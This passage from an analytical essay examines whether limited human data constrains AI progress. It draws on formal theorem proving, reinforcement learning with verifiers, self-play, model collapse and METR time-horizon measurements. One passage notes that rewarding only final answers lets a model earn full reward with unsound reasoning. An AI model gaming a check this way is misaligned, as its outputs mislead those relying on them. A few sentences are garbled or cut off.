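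Around nine-tenths of the Lean declarations are in Mathlib, a shared library of mostly standard university mathematics. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, from 588 contributors. Even these totals overstate how much people wrote. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a contributor proves a theorem about multiplication, a program can automatically write the matching theorem about addition.

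### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

According to OpenAI's technical report (2023), GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On the AMC 10, a contest for American students in tenth grade and below, it scored 30 points out of 150, less than the 37.5 it would have earned by leaving every question blank.

Programs that wrote formal proofs were also weak. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results on miniF2F, a set of school contest problems translated into formal languages. The best result from before July 2024 was 43.4 per cent, not far above the 36.6 per cent of a system from 2022.

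That July, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. They scored 28 out of 42 points, in the silver-medal range. Gold medals began at 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind (2024). AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its three problems, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

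Language models that reason in ordinary English learned to find correct answers before they could write sound proofs. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74 per cent on the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. The following spring, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' full solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks, and none of the other models tested at the time earned more than 5 per cent.

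This weakness did not last. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 at the IMO, enough for gold, with proofs in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists another gold-level result, from Aristotle, a system that works in Lean. It also lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. In July 2026, AFP reported that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks at that year's IMO.

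Open problems then became the more informative test, because a model cannot solve them from memory. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, even when the motion starts out smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. A month later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of further results, which on average took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

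Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the proof within a day and that several independent programs confirmed it.

### How AlphaProof learned from its own proofs

AlphaProof is a well-documented example of training with a verifier. Its developers first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, making roughly 50 passes over the data. They then fine-tuned it on 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib, only about 5 million tokens.

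Each of these steps pairs the state of an unfinished proof with a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward. For example, to prove that there is always a prime larger than n, a useful tactic is to introduce the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean carries out the tactic and shows what remains to be proved.

After this preparation, AlphaProof repeated a cycle:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a problem and tells AlphaProof, at random, either to prove the statement or to disprove it.
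2. The network suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program tries the most promising tactics, which lead to new states, and asks the network for suggestions again.
3. Lean rejects invalid tactics and confirms any complete proof or disproof.
4. The system throws away failed attempts and trains the network on the successful ones, so that it becomes more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. A tenth of each training batch still comes from Mathlib.
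5. The matchmaker favours problems that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It gives low priority to those that AlphaProof always solves or keeps failing, and allows a longer search after a failure.

The search matters because it can find proofs that the network would rarely write unaided. The network then learns from these proofs, so the next search is more efficient and can solve harder problems.

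A chess program can play millions of games from one starting position, but a theorem prover needs a new statement each time. Only a few thousand suitable problems existed in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues collected about a million problems in ordinary language and had a version of Gemini translate them into Lean. To train this translator, experts translated 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50. Gemini then produced more examples. In a later round, the researchers kept a translation only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to an expert's version, which brought the translator's training set to about 70,000 examples.

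The translator produced about 80 million formal statements, around 360 times the number of theorems in Mathlib. This comparison overstates the advantage of the synthetic data, because the statements came without proofs, unlike Mathlib's theorems, and included an average of 80 versions of each human problem. Many translations were wrong, and even on a sample of IMO problems the translator was right only 60 per cent of the time. But a wrong translation is usually still a valid mathematical statement, which AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

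Fine-tuning AlphaProof on human proofs took about 10 chip-days on Google's AI chips, while translating the problems and running the cycle took about 180,000. Almost all of this computation therefore went to material that models had produced.

The table shows the percentage of problems the finished system solved with different amounts of computation. The Putnam problems come from an undergraduate contest, and the IMO set leaves out geometry.

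| Computation per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 chip-days of extra training | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 chip-days of extra training | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

For the extra training, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof ran its usual cycle on them. Gemini had only 791 pairs of problems and variants as examples. Between the first row and the last, the share of Putnam problems solved doubled with almost no additional human data, but with 360,000 times as much computation.

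AlphaProof was much weaker in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, than in number theory or algebra. With the most extra training, it solved 20.3 per cent of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7 per cent in number theory and 72.6 per cent in algebra. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, with a success rate of 33.3 per cent on IMO problems, compared with 81.3 per cent in algebra. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with less useful practice in combinatorics. But experts also struggled to state one of the 2024 combinatorics problems in Lean, so the subject may be harder to formalize.

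### Rewarding only the final answer

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a simpler verifier. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues gave a general-purpose language model mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning in ordinary language, and a program compared its final answer with the correct one. The method required no translation into Lean and no search program to guide individual steps.

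For each problem, the model made a group of attempts. The training method scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, training runs into the cold-start problem.

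Guo and colleagues trained one version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions after pretraining. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This is one of the clearest results against the pace claim, because the pretraining text did not change. The model still needed problems and answers from humans, but it generated the reasoning that it learned from.

If only the final answer is checked, a model can get full reward for bad reasoning. For example, when a contest asks for the largest number with some property, a model may guess the number from small cases and never prove that nothing larger works. This probably helps explain why models that did well on the AIME did so badly in *Proof or Bluff?* a few months after R1 appeared.

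Later systems also learned from judgments of whole proofs. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek had experts grade model-written proofs and trained a second model to imitate their grading. That model then scored new proofs during RL. The company reported gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO problems. A learned grader can make mistakes that Lean would not, but it can assess proofs written in ordinary language, and training it requires far fewer human examples than teaching a model to write proofs by imitating human ones.

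### AlphaGeometry's invented theorems

AlphaProof and R1 practised on problems people had written, but AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that solved the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO, did not. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team made AlphaGeometry's training data.

A program drew random diagrams of points, lines and circles. A second program applied the rules of geometry to each diagram until it could deduce nothing new. For each deduced fact, it traced back through the steps to find the smallest set of assumptions needed to prove it. Those assumptions and the fact formed a theorem, and the steps formed its proof.

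Some proofs used points that the theorem did not mention. For example, a proof that two angles of a triangle are equal might use the midpoint of one side. The program removed such points from the assumptions and made adding them a step in the proof. Adding useful points is the hardest part of geometry for ordinary deduction programs, because a diagram allows infinitely many extra points and few of them help.

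The process produced about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which required extra points. Trinh and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on these theorems and proofs. For each problem, the deduction program derived everything it could, the language model proposed an extra point, and the two steps repeated.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past IMO geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method and an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists. Its deduction program solved 14 on its own, so a good part of the ability came from hand-written rules. The rest came from a language model trained entirely on theorems generated by a program. With a fifth of this data, the system still solved 21.

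These theorems are fully synthetic data, because a program generated both the problems and the solutions. AlphaProof's 80 million statements are only partly synthetic, since each began as a human problem. AlphaGeometry is therefore the clearest exception to the universal form of the precondition claim. The exception is narrow, because plane geometry has few enough rules to write down and a random diagram usually yields something worth proving. In most other branches of mathematics, random statements would be trivial, false or uninteresting.

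### How much the human starting point mattered

A defender of the data-availability model can reply that the other systems started from a great deal of natural data. AlphaProof was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of human text before it began proving theorems. Zhou and colleagues argue that the success of o1 and R1 depended on huge mathematical datasets for pretraining. In their own experiments, they took a model with about a billion parameters and continued training it on mathematical web pages for 15 billion tokens, which raised its average score on a group of mathematics tests from 11.2 to 23.8 per cent.

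Better use of existing text probably also contributed to this progress. If developers' mathematical datasets grew as much as the public ones, which went from 14.7 to 279 billion tokens, the data term in the refitted scaling law would have fallen by about two-thirds. That should have made base models considerably better at mathematics and given RL more correct attempts to reinforce.

Human work also determined what AlphaProof could attempt. In 2024, Mathlib lacked so many of the definitions used in olympiad geometry that Hubert and colleagues could not state many of the problems, so they left the subject to AlphaGeometry 2. More practice in Lean could not have made up for the missing definitions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also builds directly on Mathlib, which already contained an expert-checked statement of the conjecture. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*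 (Rubinstein, 2026) includes a census of the published results that the proof uses.

Natural data may have entered OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result through other mathematicians' unpublished drafts. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year and put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours of a solution. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its researchers and agents never saw the pair's work before it was public. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. The two proofs differ significantly. If drafts like these do reach the training data, mathematicians who use the models are supplying natural data that counts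 of public text leave out.

These systems did need human mathematics, as the reply says, but that does not explain how fast they progressed. Earlier theorem provers could also learn from Mathlib, yet their best score on miniF2F rose by only 7 points in about two years. AlphaProof reached 96 per cent with two minutes of search on one chip. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaProof used far more computation and a corrected version of the test, but the supply of human proofs did not change enough to account for the difference.

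Models now also write far more mathematics than people have put online. According to the OpenAI figures that Willison quotes, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. That is nearly nine times the size of OpenWebMath. The Riemann proof has about nine times as many lines as Mathlib, which has nearly two million according to Lean's website. Length is a poor measure of content, and much of this output is failed attempts or routine steps. It still shows that developers who have a verifier to separate good proofs from bad ones no longer depend on people for new examples.

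The proofs suggest that models are doing more than copying the style of human ones. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library, though differences in subject matter may explain part of this. The AI-written proofs were also more repetitive. A proof that repeats an argument can be shortened by proving the argument once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible shortening of this kind, and Mathlib's achieved 73 per cent. One would expect this from a model trained with a checker, since Lean accepts any correct proof, however repetitive.

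Of the three versions of the data-availability claim, the pace claim fits the evidence from mathematics worst. The sharpest gains came when developers gave models a way to practise, and R1-Zero improved with no change in its pretraining data. The level claim fits only slightly better. By late 2026, AI could prove famous conjectures in Lean, although human-written Lean proofs amount to a tiny fraction of the code or ordinary text available for training.

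A weaker form of the precondition claim still holds. Outside plane geometry, a model needed enough human mathematics to solve some problems before it could learn from its successes, and it needed human definitions to state the problems. It is unclear how much human mathematics is enough, and to find out, researchers would have to retrain a system like AlphaProof with, for example, a tenth of the text or a tenth of the problems. Mathematicians and some computer scientists dispute whether learning from its own successes gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The ease of checking answers may explain the speed of progress better than any property of the data.

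## Experiments on synthetic data, self-play and transfer

R1-Zero became far better at contest mathematics with no new pretraining text. RL may have taught the model mathematics that it could not do before, or the model may have already been able to solve most of the problems occasionally and RL made it do so reliably. In the second case, the ability came from the pretraining data, and the result is much weaker evidence against the data-availability model. Since 2025, researchers have run many controlled experiments to find out which explanation is closer to the truth, nearly all on models far smaller than the leading ones.

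### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 per cent, a pass@32 of 48 per cent and a pass@256 of 99 per cent. Researchers average these figures over a whole test, and training can raise one average while lowering another. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90 per cent of the time but never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

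Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more mathematics, code and visual problems on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead when each model had 128 attempts per problem. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its RL-trained version could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote, instead raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

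*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) got similar results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Test and training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.2 |
| MATH-500, standard RL | 77.5 | 86.6 | 89.7 | 93.0 |
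| MATH-500, RL on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4 | 20.9 | 31.8 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, standard RL | 10.8 | 22.6 | 30.9 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025, RL on unsolved problems | 9.9 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 63.3 |

Some of the base models' successes after many attempts may be luck, since a contest answer is often a single number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is correct too, and reports that RL then improves results at every k. But Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in code, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

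Chen and colleagues accept the pattern but dispute what it means. In their standard RL setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If at least one succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is already close to 100 per cent, so further training on that problem can hardly raise it. The training still shifts the model towards the solutions it already produces most often, so it stops solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally. During RL, the model became able to solve a fair number of the problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

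They then concentrated the training on problems where all eight attempts had failed, giving a small weight to those with one success. With the relative scoring used for R1-Zero, a model would learn nothing from eight failures, but their method makes each wrong attempt less likely. The "unsolved problems" rows in the table show the results of this training. The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30, and on the other tests pass@256 was only equal to or slightly above the base model's.

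*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and succeeded on 23.5 per cent of attempts on average. Longer training has given mixed results. In another run, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent under lenient marking when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. But in Chen and colleagues' standard run, training for 20 passes over the problems instead of five barely changed pass@1 on two hard tests and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

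### Controlling what the model saw first

None of these experiments could establish what the base model had learned in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, addressed this limitation by building the pretraining data themselves. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

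On problems of the same length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42 points. The best training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Training on problems of 17 to 20 operations was hampered by the cold-start problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this affects the problems that most need new reasoning.

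A second experiment comes close to testing the precondition claim. Zhang and colleagues kept the arithmetic the same but changed the setting of the stories, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. They varied the amount of pretraining data in the new setting, and included only two-operation problems. When these problems made up 0.1 per cent of the data or less, RL failed to carry the model's skill over to the new setting. When they made up 1 per cent, roughly 100 million tokens, RL worked even on problems of 20 operations. A small amount of simple data was therefore both necessary and sufficient in this experiment, but the threshold may be very different for a large model trained on real text.

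Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills that it has learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which it did, but could not reproduce the effect in its own setting. There, RL on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had first seen examples of two-problem chains. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on single steps made 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks and never wrote a correct program. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL on five-step chains also failed completely until the model was briefly trained on combined examples. This warm-up worked even though only 77 per cent of its answers were correct.

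### Long tasks and the meaning of a new ability

RL looks better on tasks that take many steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, as long as the agents could take enough steps. The search agent in *KARL* (2026) solved more problems in two attempts than its base model did in 16.

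RL had mainly taught the agents to recover from errors and had not improved their individual decisions overall. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situation, the RL-trained one chose the better action in 46.8 per cent of coding cases and 42.8 per cent of cases in a simple navigation game. After a deliberate mistake, it chose better about two-thirds of the time in both tasks.

This makes it hard to separate reliability from ability. An agent that takes the right step 70 per cent of the time will complete a 30-step task without a mistake about twice in 100,000 attempts. At 95 per cent, it will succeed about one time in five. In a test with 256 attempts, the first agent would almost certainly appear unable to do the task and the second able, although both know every step.

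*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term "capability expansion" for problems that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. This definition is too strict for forecasting. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and an ability that appears once in a million attempts is of little use. RL can therefore add practical abilities even when all their components came from pretraining.

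### Self-play without human problems

R1-Zero still practised on problems that people had written. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead had one model both write the problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or reconstructing the program from examples. The system discards programs that crash, load unsafe packages or give different results on two runs, and it checks every answer by running code.

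The same model writes problems and tries to solve them. For each problem it writes, it receives a reward of 1 minus its success rate at solving that problem, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A problem it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average on six mathematics tests from 27.5 to 38.4 per cent, and the average of a version already specialized in code from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent. Larger models gained more.

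The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage, since the model had already learned from ordinary pretraining text. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the first model averaged 37.0 on the same tests, so self-play improved the base model about as much as conventional fine-tuning had. That is impressive for a method that used no human-written exercises, but it does not show that self-play achieves more than human data can.

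*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the Python check. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the answers match it, and the Solver trains on questions where between three and seven do. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent in three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

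Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, investigated the decline by having GPT-5.6 Sol check samples of the questions. The share that made sense fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. R-Zero's filter lowered the share further, to 27.6 per cent, probably because questions with missing or contradictory information tend to make a Solver give inconsistent answers. The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 59.5 per cent of a sample. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers also fell, from 79 to 63 per cent.

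To test whether bad questions were a cause of the decline, Li and colleagues trained two models on 1,273 questions each. The sets were identical except that GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired 507 invalid questions in one. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9 per cent and the other scored 46.5. Their improved system, R-Quest, first learns to recognize invalid questions and penalizes repetition. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.75 points above the base model, while R-Zero was 11.57 points below it. But R-Quest learned to recognize bad questions from labels produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

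Other successors use external tools during training. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) has a model write easier versions of problems it cannot solve and checks the proofs in Lean, much as AlphaProof did with its variants. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains on images that the system draws with code, and its 8-billion-parameter model was still improving in the fifth round.

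*RemoteZero* (2026) trains models to find places in satellite and aerial images. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent over six rounds, then began to level off. Progress resumed when the researchers enlarged the pool of questions, so self-play had got more out of the existing data but had not removed the need for more.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik and Dolev (2026) go further and use no pretraining text. They start with two untrained models. One writes programs for a simple universal computer, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. With more computation, the second model gets steadily better at predicting natural data, although it has never trained on any. This is a proof of concept, far from a useful language model, but it suggests that some of the structure in natural data is general enough to learn without natural data.

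### Rewritten text and model collapse

Developers also generate text for pretraining. A language model can rewrite web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers, or write textbook-style passages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares these methods across about 600 models, using synthetic text alone and mixed with web text. Even the fully synthetic collections started from human writing, because the generator rewrote web pages or used them as seeds for its textbook passages. Rewriting can make a page easier for a model to learn from, but any fact that was not on the page has to come from the generator.

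When each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, rare material gradually disappears and the output becomes more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) traces it to experiments that Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 sentences to train the next one. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the next model cannot learn it. Such losses would do most harm in domains that had little data to begin with.

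Keeping the original data changes the result because the rare expression stays in the training set. If each generation adds as much synthetic text as there was original text, the original still makes up an eleventh of the total after ten generations. None of it remains after the first generation if new synthetic text replaces the existing data each time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that accumulating real data can reduce it.

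*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation protects against collapse only under certain conditions. Adding a small share of real data may not be enough either. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) retrained a generative model on artificial data with 10 per cent fresh samples each round, and the model's output still drifted further from the original. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

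*Context Collapse* also cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Yet developers regularly improve models with far larger shares, probably in large part because they select which synthetic data to use. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic data regain their normal benefits when there is a way to verify them. AlphaFold 2's developers used two safeguards, keeping only its confident predictions and mixing them with measured structures. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models. A strong labeller answers each new batch of synthetic questions, the batches accumulate, and each generation is trained from the same base model.

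### From code to mathematics, and from mathematics to other subjects

*Absolute Zero* trained only on programs, so its gains in mathematics are a case of transfer. Zhao and colleagues compare them with the gains of six models that other teams had trained with RL on human-selected coding problems, which improved by an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. That average exaggerates the difference, because four of the six started from the instruction-tuned model, which already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same code model as *Absolute Zero* gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while *Absolute Zero* gained 15.2.

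The gain also varies greatly between models. When Huang and colleagues tested the same method, mathematics scores rose by about 4 points in two Qwen3 models but by only 0.6 and 0.2 points in two models built on Meta's Llama. Practice in code may bring out mathematical ability only in models that acquired it in earlier training.

Training on mathematics can help in other subjects. R-Zero trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics questions, and its score on tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2 per cent. With questions from an untrained Challenger, the score still rose to 28.5 per cent, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on the two models improving together. Some of the gain may come from practice at giving answers in the expected form. R-Quest also trained its model on mathematics, and the coding score rose from 58.8 to 62.7 per cent, although Li and colleagues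 reported the best of five rounds for each subject, which favours the method.

Transfer within mathematics can be weaker than these figures suggest. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69 per cent, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on separate skills did not reliably help with tasks that combined them. A plausible explanation is that general habits, such as working step by step, transfer more easily than knowledge of how to combine particular methods.

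### Where the new information comes from

A model's unchecked output contains nothing that the model and its prompt did not supply. Checking it adds information, and the amount depends on how uncertain the result was. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.54 bits when it succeeds one time in eight, and about 0.01 bits when it succeeds one time in 1,000. If it always or never succeeds, the check provides nothing. This is why problems at the edge of a model's ability make the best practice. Search can help by finding successes that would otherwise be too rare, as it did for AlphaProof.

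A worked solution from a stronger model can provide far more than one bit of information, because it shows what to do at every step. That would explain why distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems models could solve. In *Irreducible Supervision*, a model with 2.5 times as many training examples did as well in 64 attempts as an RL-trained one in 512.

R-Zero's early progress is compatible with this account, even though nothing outside the model checked its answers. A majority of ten answers is usually more reliable than a single answer, so the model could learn to give its most common answer the first time. This training makes better use of abilities the model already has, and it stops working when the majority is wrong too often.

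Generated data therefore help most when a checker, simulator or search adds something the model lacks. The cost of this varies greatly between domains. Python and Lean can check millions of attempts cheaply. Simulators work nearly as well for walking robots, but not for robots that handle objects. For a new drug, the most reliable check is still a laboratory experiment.

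## Comparisons of progress across many domains at once

If plentiful data or easy checking speeds up progress, measuring many domains on one scale should show the effect. Exam scores don't provide such a scale, so METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, uses human working time. It defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

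### Task length as a common unit

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks. They had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, extends the measure to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software. It relies almost entirely on published scores, to which METR fitted this curve:

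p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as a quarter on a four-option question. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

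METR estimated both h and β where scores for separate tasks or difficulty levels were public. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed β was 0.6 and calculated h from the score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave results within 25 per cent of the full method's, but it can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from the length of a typical task in the benchmark.

In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, where a model operates programs and websites designed for people, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

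This fits the claim that data supply affects the level of ability better than the claim that it affects the pace of improvement. People have published far more code than recordings of themselves clicking through menus, which could explain the short horizons on computer-use tasks, but the shortage did not slow the rate of improvement. Poor mouse control may also explain part of the gap. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the failures it sampled.

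Tesla's software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, whereas one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. It took the average distance between takeovers from a website that collects drivers' reports, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to get the length of drive that the software has an even chance of completing if takeovers happen at random.

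A shortage of recordings probably doesn't explain the slow pace. *On the ordering of miracles*, a December 2023 blog post by Educating Silicon, puts Tesla's driving data at 250 million miles. At METR's assumed speeds, that is at least 475 years of driving, more than 40 times as long as Xiaomi's gripper recordings. Driving also tolerates far fewer errors than most benchmark tasks do. Still, Tesla may not be representative of self-driving as a whole. Drivers may switch the software on only where they trust it, and METR thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary figures, is probably far ahead.

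### Doubts about the time horizons

Many of the human completion times behind these horizons are rough estimates. METR's Thomas Kwa attempted 28 problems from MATH, a contest-mathematics benchmark, to estimate how long they take. The times for a programming benchmark came from his preparation for job interviews.

A time horizon is also informative only if task length predicts difficulty, and sometimes it hardly does. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes, so METR left video out of its main comparison. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI points out that a similar analysis of chess would have given early 1990s computers horizons of hours or days. It also notes that the best software horizon of early 2025 was about an hour, but only 15 minutes if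 the model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and would be under a minute at 99 per cent if the fitted curve held that far.

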